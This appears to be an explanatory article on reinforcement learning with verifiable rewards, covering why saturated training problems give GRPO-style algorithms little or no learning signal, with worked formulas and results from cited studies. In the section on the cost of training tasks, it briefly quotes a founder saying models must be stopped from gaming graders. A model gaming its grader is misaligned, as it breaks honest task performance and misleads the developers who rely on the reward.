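# Saturated verifiable rewards and the loss of learning signal in reinforcement learning

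## Verifiable rewards, pass rates and group comparison

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose outcome a program can mark right or wrong. The model writes an answer, the program scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLVR is used to train models that reason at length about mathematics and code, and it depends on the model failing some of the time. Once a model solves nearly all its training problems, almost every answer earns the same score. The usual algorithms learn from differences between scores, so learning slows or stops.

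The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI on training open models. Until then, developers had mostly scored answers with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a checker. For mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with a known one (*DéjàQ*, 2026); for code, it runs a test suite. The Tülu team assembled 29,946 training prompts: 7,473 from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 7,500 from MATH (competition problems) and 14,973 instructions with a constraint a program can test.

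Even an answer matcher takes some preparation, because the same number can be written in many ways. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a language model to rewrite competition problems so that every answer is an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c.

### One problem through one training step

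Suppose the problem is a competition question whose answer is 204. The model samples eight complete responses, called rollouts, which form a group of size G = 8. The checker looks only at the final integer in each rollout and ignores the reasoning. Six rollouts end in 204 and get reward 1, and the other two get reward 0. Real groups are often larger. The DAPO team, for example, sampled 16 rollouts per problem.

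To turn rewards into a change in the model, the algorithm uses the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model that is choosing its outputs). In the notation of Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, it reads

∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, J its average reward, x the problem, y a sampled answer and R(x, y) that answer's reward. π(y | x) is the probability the model gives the answer, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the answer more likely. The update is the average of these directions over the sampled answers, each weighted by the answer's reward.

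With rewards of 0 and 1, the raw formula makes the six correct answers more likely and ignores the two wrong ones. The update is right on average but noisy, because it depends heavily on which answers were sampled. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline from every reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the adjusted reward measures how good an outcome was compared with what was expected, rather than only how good it was.

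Subtracting the baseline does not change the average gradient. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 for any parameters, so the average of ∇ log π over the model's own answers is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. Multiplying this average by the baseline still gives zero. This argument applies only when the baseline is independent of the answer whose reward it is subtracted from.

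Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes its baseline from the group itself. The advantage of rollout i, meaning how much better it did than the baseline, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r is the list of the group's G rewards and std their standard deviation. In the example the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The update then makes the tokens (word pieces) of the six correct rollouts more likely and those of the two failures less likely, with those weights. When all eight rewards agree, every advantage is zero and the problem adds nothing to the update.

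Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out two properties of the formula. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the algorithm learns only from differences in reward between rollouts. Every token in a rollout also gets the same advantage, so if one step in the middle rescued a solution, the preamble and filler get as much credit as that step.

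The group mean breaks the independence condition because it includes each rollout's own reward, but this turns out to be harmless. Han and Hu compare it with a leave-one-out baseline, the mean of the other G − 1 rewards, which satisfies the condition. Without division by the standard deviation, the group-mean estimate is just the leave-one-out estimate multiplied by the constant (G − 1)/G. For a group of eight, this constant is 7/8, which has the same effect as a slightly smaller learning rate.

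Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. If seven of the eight rollouts succeed, the single failure is 0.875 below the mean, and the division turns that into −2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes this as a bias toward questions on which the rewards hardly vary. Dropping the division also has a drawback, because hard questions with only a few correct answers then weigh less. In practice the choice may matter little. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and found similar performance whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, by that of the whole batch, or not at all.

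### PPO and its value model

GRPO simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that the Tülu team used. PPO trains a second network, the value model, alongside the policy. At each point in an unfinished answer, the value model predicts the answer's eventual reward. Since a checker gives a reward only at the end, the basic signal at any earlier token is the change in that prediction. For example, a step that raises the predicted chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 gets +0.3. PPO computes a token's advantage by adding up the changes from that token onward, usually giving less weight to later ones. Different tokens in one answer can therefore get different advantages, and PPO can compute them from a single rollout.

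A value model is a second network, typically about as large as the policy. DeepSeek's researchers cited the memory and computing it requires as a reason for dropping it, and added that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token earns a reward. The value model's quality also affects results. In the Tülu experiments, the best GSM8K test score came from starting the value model as a copy of a trained reward model.

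Both algorithms also limit how far one update can move the policy. They clip the ratio between a token's new and old probability, commonly so that a change beyond 20 percent brings no further gain. Many versions also penalize drift from the starting model, but the DAPO team left this penalty out, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to drift.

DeepSeek's researchers first used GRPO with a learned reward model, sampling 64 answers per question. Such a model gives graded scores, which seldom tie exactly. Ties became common when developers kept the group comparison but switched to checkers that score each answer 0 or 1.

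### Pass rate, pass@1 and pass@k

The pass rate p of a problem is the probability that the checker marks a rollout correct. It depends on both the problem and the model, so it changes as training proceeds. Researchers estimate it by sampling, often with 16 rollouts and sometimes with more than 100.

Averaged over a set of problems, the pass rate is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k is. For a single problem with a known pass rate it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's code model Codex, show three programming problems with pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives them these chances of at least one success:

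| Pass rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | above 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

Pass@1 thus depends on how reliably the model solves the problems it can solve, while pass@k at large k depends mostly on the problems it rarely solves. The two measures can differ widely, as when Codex solved 28.8 percent of 164 hand-written problems with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with 100. They can also move in opposite directions during training.

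Measuring pass@k takes some care. The obvious route is to estimate p from a sample and put the estimate into the formula, but this gives too low a figure on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample selections that contain no correct answer. Take n = 4 samples of which c = 1 is correct, and let k = 2. There are six possible pairs, three of them without the correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Plugging p = 1/4 into the other formula gives 0.44. For a benchmark, one averages the estimate over all problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) restates the conditions: the samples must be independent draws from the model, and n should be reasonably large relative to k. Chen and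 colleagues used 200 samples for values of k up to 100.

### Entropy

How much extra attempts help depends on how much they differ, and the usual gauge of that is entropy. Before each token, the model has a probability for every token it could write next. The entropy of that distribution is

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

summed over all possible next tokens v. It is zero when one token is certain. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Researchers average the figure over many positions and track it through training. Low entropy means near-identical answers. In early runs with plain PPO and GRPO, the DAPO team saw entropy drop quickly, and in some groups the sampled answers came out almost the same.

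Entropy measures variation in tokens, though, and two solutions can use the same method in different words. A higher sampling temperature also makes samples more varied, because it flattens the next-token distribution. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

### Three things called saturation

A problem is saturated when the current model's pass rate on it is close to 1, though the exact threshold is a convention. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 rollouts per problem and classified a problem as saturated if more than 120 were correct, a pass rate above 15/16. They trained with groups of 16, which contain one failure on average at a pass rate of 15/16.

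A training set is saturated when it consists mostly of such problems. Kim and colleagues tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Its average accuracy was 82.6 percent, but 61 percent of the problems were already saturated by their criterion. The model solved 2,455 problems in all 128 attempts and another 2,147 in 121 to 127 of them. Average accuracy doesn't show how many problems are saturated, so *Golden Goose* (2026) counts "effective" examples, those on which the current model produces both successes and failures. That count also excludes problems on which every sampled attempt fails, since these lack contrast too.

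"Saturated" has a third use, for a score that has stopped rising. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined were saturated by this definition. If the top models are tied well below that score, they call it stagnation. Training curves can also flatten. Khatri and colleagues fit the pass rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve that levels off as computing power grows, and for their best recipe the curve's ceiling was 0.61. A run can evidently level off with a large share of its problems still unsolved, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the training problems have become too easy.

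Learning signal is lost when problems and training sets are saturated, but in practice the different meanings of "saturation" get mixed up. During RLVR, the Tülu team's 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on GSM8K's test problems. Their 70-billion-parameter model started and ended at 93.5 percent, which the team attributed to a score "already close to saturation". Here, "saturation" refers to the benchmark. The model had also trained on GSM8K's training problems, which were probably just as easy for it. But the larger run used a third of the smaller run's learning rate, so comparing the two does not show what caused the difference.

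### The supply of hard problems in 2026

A developer whose training set has saturated can look for harder problems, but strong models now solve most of the older sets. According to *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), even larger and harder curated collections cannot keep up with the demand for training signal. A hard problem is also useless without a reliable answer. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) tested five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.2, on 98 hard maths problems from an open collection, with one attempt at each. The best model solved 59, so the researchers had to pool several models to get verified solutions. Stronger models have come out since, but problems also have to be harder to challenge them.

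Outside mathematics, the checker is often the expensive part of a training task. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the companies that sell them training tasks. More than one interviewee said a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks reaching $20,000. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to stop models from gaming a grader, and several interviewees said quality control was the main obstacle to producing more tasks. The article also cites an estimate by Mechanize, which builds such tasks, that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. On those figures, if the model already solves a task every time, the laboratory usually wastes more on computing than it paid for the task.

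## Why a group of identical rewards teaches nothing

A group whose rollouts all get the same reward adds nothing to a GRPO update. A group in which almost all rollouts get the same reward adds something, but less than an evenly split group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives how much each split contributes.

### The update from one group

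Suppose k of a group's G rollouts are correct. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

GRPO's formula then gives each correct rollout an advantage of √((G − k)/k), and each incorrect one −√(k/(G − k)).

Write s for a rollout's direction, ∇ log π(y | x). The update is the average of s over the group, weighted by the advantages. All k correct rollouts share one advantage and all G − k incorrect ones share another, so the sum reduces to two averages, s̄₊ for the correct rollouts and s̄₋ for the incorrect ones:

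g = (1/G) [k√((G − k)/k) s̄₊ − (G − k)√(k/(G − k)) s̄₋] = σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋)

The last step works because both coefficients inside the brackets equal √(k(G − k)), and dividing that by G gives σ. Bay and Yearick call the result the group-standard-deviation identity. The contrast s̄₊ − s̄₋ points from the incorrect answers towards the correct ones, and σ scales the step in that direction. The identity is exact for the first update after sampling, before clipping has any effect, and omits the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

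For a group of eight, three cases look like this:

| Correct answers | σ | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each incorrect answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | (none) |

In the last row, GRPO's formula would divide zero by zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that in practice programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the result is zero. A group with no correct answers gives zero for the same reason. Subtracting the mean makes every numerator zero, so the signal is lost with or without the division, as *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) points out. The problem is easy to miss because, as He and colleagues note, loss and accuracy curves look stable while the updates do nothing.

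In the row with seven correct answers, the single failure weighs as much as all seven successes together, since 7 × 0.378 is about 2.65. A lone failure in a group of G rollouts gets a weight of −√(G − 1), which is −3.87 for 16 rollouts and −7.94 for 64. If the checker rejected that answer by mistake, the largest weight in the group pushes the model away from a correct answer. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to dividing by the standard deviation because the advantage "explodes" when rewards in a group are nearly equal. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage is bounded for a given group size, because the smallest standard deviation a mixed group can have is √(G − 1)/G. The objection is stronger for graded rewards, which can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

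### How often groups are unanimous

If a problem has pass rate p, all G rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a unanimous group is therefore

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 2.8% | below 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
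| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Bay and Yearick checked the formula on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems that records how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. The formula predicts from those pass rates that 44 percent of groups of eight will be unanimous. When they drew groups of eight from the recorded attempts, 43 percent were unanimous. Llama solved 7.2 percent of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0 percent in none. If its true pass rates on those problems are 1 and 0, groups of any size will be unanimous on them.

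Kim and colleagues used groups of 16 to train a small reasoning model on saturated problems, each of which it had solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. The formula implies that between 41 and 88 percent of groups contain no failure at those pass rates. Ordinary training on these problems moved the model's average score on five maths benchmarks from 40.6 to 40.7 percent.

### How large a group has to be

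A larger group is more likely to include a failure. As G grows, the average of σ over many groups approaches √(p(1 − p)). Smaller groups fall short of this limit, partly because some are unanimous. Chance also makes the share of correct answers vary from group to group, and since σ as a function of that share is a curve that bends downward, the variation lowers its average. Bay and Yearick approximate the fraction of the limit that a group of size G attains as

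φ ≈ 1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p))

If a developer will accept a shortfall of δ, so that φ = 1 − δ, solving for G gives what they call the group-size law:

G ≈ 1/(8δp(1 − p))

They also computed the required group sizes exactly. The law's estimates are in parentheses:

| Pass rate | 90% of the limit | 95% of the limit | 99% of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7 (5) | 11 (10) | 51 (50) |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 (6) | 14 (12) | 61 (60) |
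| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 (14) | 36 (28) | 144 (139) |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 (26) | 69 (53) | 273 (263) |

The law overestimates how much of the limit a group attains on very easy and very hard problems, where all the rewards in a group are often identical. At a pass rate of 0.95, a group of eight attains only 54 percent of the limit, while the law predicts 67 percent. At a pass rate of 0.99, the law predicts that reaching 95 percent of the limit takes about 250 rollouts, but the true number is higher.

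Larger groups are also an inefficient use of rollouts on saturated problems, because the limit that the average σ approaches is low. At a pass rate of 0.95 it is 0.22, compared with 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time. Going from 8 rollouts to 69 raises the average σ from 0.12 to 0.21, so nearly nine times the sampling less than doubles the update, although it also makes the update less noisy. The same rollouts could fill eight groups of 8 on problems with a pass rate of 0.5, each with an average σ of 0.46. These comparisons assume that the contrast s̄₊ − s̄₋ is equally large on every problem, which is true in Bay and Yearick's one-parameter model but may not be true in a real network.

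### How GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO weight easy problems

Dividing by the standard deviation biases training towards very easy and very hard questions. To remove this bias, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which omits both this division and GRPO's separate division by answer length. The advantage is then the reward minus the group mean, and the update becomes σ²(s̄₊ − s̄₋).

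Since σ is never more than 0.5, squaring it shrinks small values proportionally more than large ones. For large groups and equal contrasts, the size of the update compares as follows with that for a problem at a pass rate of 0.5:

| Pass rate | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.95 | 44% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 4% |

So GRPO favours easy problems only relative to Dr. GRPO. Under both algorithms the update shrinks to zero as a problem saturates, but it shrinks faster under Dr. GRPO.

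The two algorithms also optimize different objectives: Dr. GRPO maximizes the average pass rate, while GRPO, in the large-group limit, maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the pass rate on a problem. Bay and Yearick take the GRPO result from earlier work. The slope of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 4.6 at 0.95. Raising the pass rate by one percentage point therefore adds more than twice as much to GRPO's objective on a nearly solved problem as on one the model solves half the time, but adds the same amount to Dr. GRPO's objective in both cases.

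*DisCO* (2025) nonetheless finds that a difficulty bias persists in Dr. GRPO, with a weight of p(1 − p) on each question. This is compatible with Bay and Yearick's description of Dr. GRPO's weighting as flat, because the two papers measure different things. Dr. GRPO gives equal weight to every percentage point of success rate, but those points are slow to gain on a nearly solved problem.

At ordinary group sizes, GRPO and Dr. GRPO differ less than the table suggests. Bay and Yearick calculate that with very large groups, Big-Math problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would account for 24.7 percent of the total update under GRPO and 13.9 percent under Dr. GRPO. When they simulated training on 6,000 artificial problems with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0 and 14.3 percent. Many groups at these extremes are unanimous and contribute nothing under either algorithm. This may be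 one reason why the difference is hard to see in large runs such as those of Khatri and colleagues, who found similar performance with and without the division. GRPO still did better on the hardest quarter of the simulated problems, raising their average pass rate to 0.99 in 150 steps, compared with 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. But each artificial problem has a single parameter of its own, so the simulation can't show whether practice on one problem helps with another.

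DAPO keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ, but uses dynamic sampling to replace unanimous groups with mixed ones, which requires extra rollouts. *DAPO* argues that the zero gradients from unanimous groups shrink a batch's average gradient and also make it noisier, because fewer problems contribute to it. Saturated problems still carry a fair amount of weight when they produce a mixed group. With groups of eight, a mixed group from a problem with a pass rate of 0.95 has an average σ of 0.35, compared with 0.47 at a pass rate of 0.5.

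*Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li et al., 2026) argues that discarding unanimous groups has a side effect. It multiplies the average advantage of correct answers by 1/(1 − p^(G−1)) and that of incorrect answers by 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)). At a pass rate p of 0.95 and a group size G of eight, the factors are 3.3 and almost exactly 1. The first is larger because most correct answers to an easy problem are in all-correct groups, where their advantage is zero, and discarding those groups removes the zeros from the average.

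On hard problems the asymmetry is reversed. At a pass rate of 0.1, the penalty on incorrect answers grows by a factor of 1.92, while the advantage of correct ones barely changes. Gan and colleagues conclude that the model learns to avoid its failures when it should learn from its rare successes. The formula doesn't fully support this conclusion. The advantages in every surviving group still sum to zero, so the filter alone doesn't change the balance between successes and failures within an update. Gan and colleagues gained about five points on average over existing methods by doubling the advantage of correct answers on hard problems, which does change that balance.

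### Whether other algorithms avoid the problem

GRPO's exact zeros come from comparing rollouts within a group. The weak signal behind them is more general. Over all the answers a model could give, s averages to zero. If S₊ and S₋ are its averages over all possible correct and incorrect answers, then

pS₊ + (1 − p)S₋ = 0

The gradient of the pass rate is pS₊, because only correct answers earn a reward. Combining the two facts gives

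∇p = p(1 − p)(S₊ − S₋)

This formula contains no baseline, so even a perfect baseline does not remove the factor p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99.

In principle, the contrast S₊ − S₋ could grow as failures become rarer and make up for the small factor. A theorem that predates GRPO limits how far this can go. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that, for a single input x with expected reward V,

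‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD(reward)^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the output in tokens, and γ measures how strongly a small change in the parameters can affect the model's raw next-token scores. STD(reward) is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers, which is √(p(1 − p)) for pass-or-fail rewards. As long as γ stays bounded, the gradient must approach zero as the standard deviation does, whether the rewards become uniformly good or uniformly bad. Because L can run to thousands of tokens, the bound is loose and gives little idea of how fast the gradient shrinks in a real run.

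Razin and colleagues extended the result to PPO with a value baseline. This adds a term to the bound that grows with the distance the policy has moved since sampling and is zero at the start of each round of updates.

They also looked for the effect in GPT-2 and T5, two older language models, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many inputs had poor rewards with almost no spread, and reinforcement learning did little to improve them. The experiments used Adam, the standard optimizer, which rescales the gradient of a whole batch. Rescaling doesn't help an input with a tiny gradient, because the gradients from the other inputs in the batch are scaled by the same factor. Higher learning rates, temperature changes and an entropy bonus weren't enough either. A short phase of supervised training beforehand did help, since imitating a reference answer gives a gradient even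 when all the model's own answers earn the same reward. On some datasets, after supervised training on 1 percent of the inputs, reinforcement learning reached 96 percent of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

The inputs in those experiments were stuck at low rewards, where a vanishing gradient does obvious harm. On a saturated problem, the small gradient accurately reflects how little the model can still gain there. At a pass rate of 0.99, for example, it can improve by at most one percentage point. The lost signal matters only if further training on the problem would have made the model better at something else.

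#### Learned and tracked baselines

PPO's value model avoids advantages of exactly zero. If it predicts a pass rate of 0.95, a success gets an advantage of 0.05 even when no rollout in the batch fails. But nearly every answer the model gives receives this same small advantage, and s, the gradient of an answer's log-probability, averages to zero over all answers. The individual updates therefore mostly cancel over many samples, and until they do, they add noise.

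*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) makes the comparison with GRPO more precise by breaking a rollout's advantage into the changes in the probability of success at each step. For very large groups, GRPO then credits steps in the same average direction as an algorithm with a learned value model, apart from the division by σ. Smaller groups add sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√G as the group size G grows.

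A value model can still provide more learning signal from a single correct answer. Suppose one step in a solution lowers the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.6 and the next step restores it. An accurate value model gives the recovery more credit than the rest of the answer, whereas GRPO gives every token zero advantage when all the answers in the group are correct. The size of this benefit depends on the value model's accuracy.

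*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) replaced the value model with a running estimate of each problem's pass rate. The model answers a problem once per step, and the advantage is the reward minus the estimate from before that answer. The more the model has changed since it last saw the problem, the faster the estimate discounts old results. In the paper's GRPO comparison run with Qwen3-8B, the share of rollouts in groups with identical rewards rose from about 60 percent to over 80 percent. With the running estimate, advantages within 0.0001 of zero stayed rare throughout training, but the share within 0.02 of zero grew as the model mastered its problems.

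Xu and Ding describe this growth as accurate prediction rather than lost signal, because these rollouts still contribute to the gradient. The distinction matters little for the mastered problem itself, since an advantage of 0.01 produces almost no learning. On five competition benchmarks, their method scored 63.8 percent, compared with 60.4 for GRPO, when they took the most common of 32 answers. The average accuracy of single answers was nearly the same, at 56.0 percent compared with 55.7. Their method also sampled problems with uncertain outcomes more often, which may account for part of the gain.

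#### Normalizing over the whole batch

Hu and colleagues describe two ways to normalize advantages over the batch, which treat unanimous groups differently. The plain version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the batch's mean reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. If 70 percent of all rollouts in a batch are correct, every rollout in an all-correct group gets an advantage of +0.65. This advantage is far from zero, but it again pushes the model towards nearly everything it already does on that problem, so the pushes mostly cancel.

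The other version first subtracts the group mean, so unanimous groups go back to zero, and then normalizes over the batch. Hu and colleagues recommend it for complex tasks, partly because the subtraction filters out uninformative samples. Giving unanimous groups no weight evidently did little harm when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems with Python. This version averaged 24.1 percent on competition benchmarks, compared with 22.6 percent for GRPO and 21.9 percent for PPO.

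### What still moves the model

The model can still change when the reward term is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that a group with identical rewards still has a gradient if the objective includes a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty pulls the model back towards the reference.

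*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a direct test. The researchers sampled 512 rollouts per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and selected 190 MATH problems whose rollouts were either all correct or all wrong. They then trained on this "Zero-Variance MATH" set with GRPO, using groups of eight and a KL coefficient of only 0.001. The advantages vanished, so the KL penalty dominated the update. Training mainly held the model near its starting point and did not improve its abilities.

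The result matches what the formula predicts, but the experiment adds only modest support. The set mixes problems the model always solved with problems it never solved, so it doesn't isolate saturation. Getting 512 identical outcomes also doesn't prove that a pass rate is exactly 0 or 1, since a problem with a pass rate of 0.999 has a 60 percent chance of producing 512 successes in a row. The average advantage, one of the quantities the researchers plotted, is also a weak indicator, because GRPO's advantages average to zero over the rollouts of any group, whether its rewards are mixed or identical.

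Many developers now leave out the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the penalty made sense with learned reward models, which become unreliable when the policy's answers drift too far from their training data. A rule-based checker doesn't have this weakness, and dropping the penalty saves the memory and compute that the reference model needs. Without the penalty, a group with identical rewards contributes nothing to the gradient.

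Extra rewards can also affect training when the correctness rewards are identical. Some developers add a small bonus or penalty for an answer's length or format. *EFRame* (2025) warns that when all answers in a group are equally correct, these secondary rewards determine the advantages, and the model may learn to avoid correct answers because they are long. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because the advantages no longer reflect how small the secondary reward was. Suppose eight correct answers earn 1 point each and one of them loses 0.01 for running slightly too long. Its advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer. Dr. GRPO would give it about −0.009. DAPO has a length penalty too, but its filter checks only correctness, so it discards such a group.

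Finally, a unanimous group can affect training when an algorithm uses the same batch for several updates. Kaddour (2026) studied this in *Target Policy Optimization*, using a version of GRPO whose KL penalty discourages divergence from the model that sampled the batch. On the first pass, a unanimous group has no effect. Mixed groups then change the shared parameters, and on later passes the penalty on the unanimous group pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

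To test whether this pull was useful, Kaddour trained a small transformer on sequences of eight binary tokens, rewarding it only when the whole output was correct. Removing unanimous groups from the loss raised the final error from 6.3 to 29.7 percent, averaged over 30 runs. Early in training, about 90 percent of all groups were unanimous failures and very few were unanimous successes, so the experiment provides little evidence about saturated problems. It does suggest that deleting unanimous groups can remove a stabilizing force along with the wasted computation in runs that reuse batches and keep a KL penalty.

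## How much of a training run is lost to saturation

The loss depends on the model, the training problems and how long the model has trained. It is easy to overstate because many papers count all-correct and all-wrong groups together, since both give GRPO a zero gradient. Only all-correct groups are a sign of saturation. All-wrong groups come from problems that are still too hard, and they usually become rarer as the model improves.

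Bay and Yearick's figure for Big-Math, 44 percent of groups of eight, includes both all-correct and all-wrong groups and is for a model that isn't being trained. The share falls slowly as groups get larger, to 32 percent for groups of 16 and 17 percent for groups of 64. But training can raise it. When Bay and Yearick simulated GRPO on artificial problems with the same initial pass rates, the share of unanimous groups rose towards 100 percent as the model mastered the problems.

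### Counts from real runs

*DAPO* plots the share of problems on which every sampled answer was correct, which kept increasing during training. Bay and Yearick read the values off the plot and found that the curve levels off below 100 percent. They could reproduce its shape by gradually raising the Big-Math pass rates, adjusting only the speed of the rise. This fit accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the curve, but it is only weak support for their explanation, because a generic levelling-off curve with two adjustable numbers accounted for 98 percent.

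According to Bay and Yearick, the plot uses 32 samples per problem. The training groups had only 16 samples, so they were probably all correct more often than the plot shows.

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 MATH problems, with a group of eight answers per problem. The share of all-correct groups rose from almost zero to over 50 percent in the first 50 steps, roughly one pass through the data, and then settled at about 75 percent. At step 250, only about 5 percent of groups were all-wrong. Xu and colleagues estimate that some 3,000 problems were still useful late in training. That estimate excludes only the all-correct problems, and excluding the all-wrong ones too leaves about 2,400, a fifth of the original set.

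Harder problems delay saturation. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, studied the reuse of old rollouts and recorded how many groups their GRPO baseline discarded. They used 40,306 problems from DeepScaleR, a harder maths collection, and drew 256 problems per step with eight rollouts each. The averages over the first 200 steps were:

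| Model size | All correct | All wrong | Mixed | Mixed groups per batch of 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 4.8% | 61.5% | 33.8% | 87 |
| 1.7 billion | 8.6% | 47.4% | 44.0% | 113 |
| 4 billion | 21.1% | 30.1% | 48.8% | 125 |

The total loss shrinks as models grow, but a larger share of it comes from saturation. All-correct groups make up 7 percent of discarded groups for the smallest model and 41 percent for the largest. Xu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with the same group size, so the choice of problems probably explains most of the difference between 21 and 75 percent.

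Yoo and colleagues also tested the models on 5,000 of the problems before training. The 4-billion-parameter model produced no all-correct groups, and 49.5 percent of its groups were all-wrong. So its all-correct groups appeared during training. Memorization can't be the main reason, because 200 steps cover the collection only about 1.3 times, and most problems were new to the model when it trained on them. Some of the early rise may come from the model learning to format its answers as the checker expects.

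Groups can also be all wrong for reasons other than difficulty. In *TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, all-wrong groups made up more than half of all groups early on and then declined, while all-correct groups persisted throughout. The method cuts answers off at 4,096 tokens or fewer, so some of the early answers may have failed because they were cut off.

### Code, agents and classification

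Measurements outside mathematics rarely separate all-correct groups from all-wrong ones. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 500 short Python problems from MBPP, with test suites as the checker, and found that 41.2 percent of groups were unanimous. The model solved 76.9 percent of the MBPP test problems before training, so probably many of the unanimous groups were all-correct.

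In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate a phone's screen. The share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14 percent at the start to 48 percent later in training. They attribute the rise to the model's choices becoming more predictable, which makes both all-correct and all-wrong groups more common. They give only the combined figure, so the part due to saturation is unknown.

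Saturation can also be present from the first step. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reports group outcomes for three text-classification tasks at the start of reinforcement learning, with groups of eight. On contracts, 75.8 percent of groups were all-correct and 5.3 percent were all-wrong. The figures were 69.5 and 8.6 percent on paper reviews, and 57.0 and 14.6 percent on hospital readmissions.

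### The same total with a different make-up

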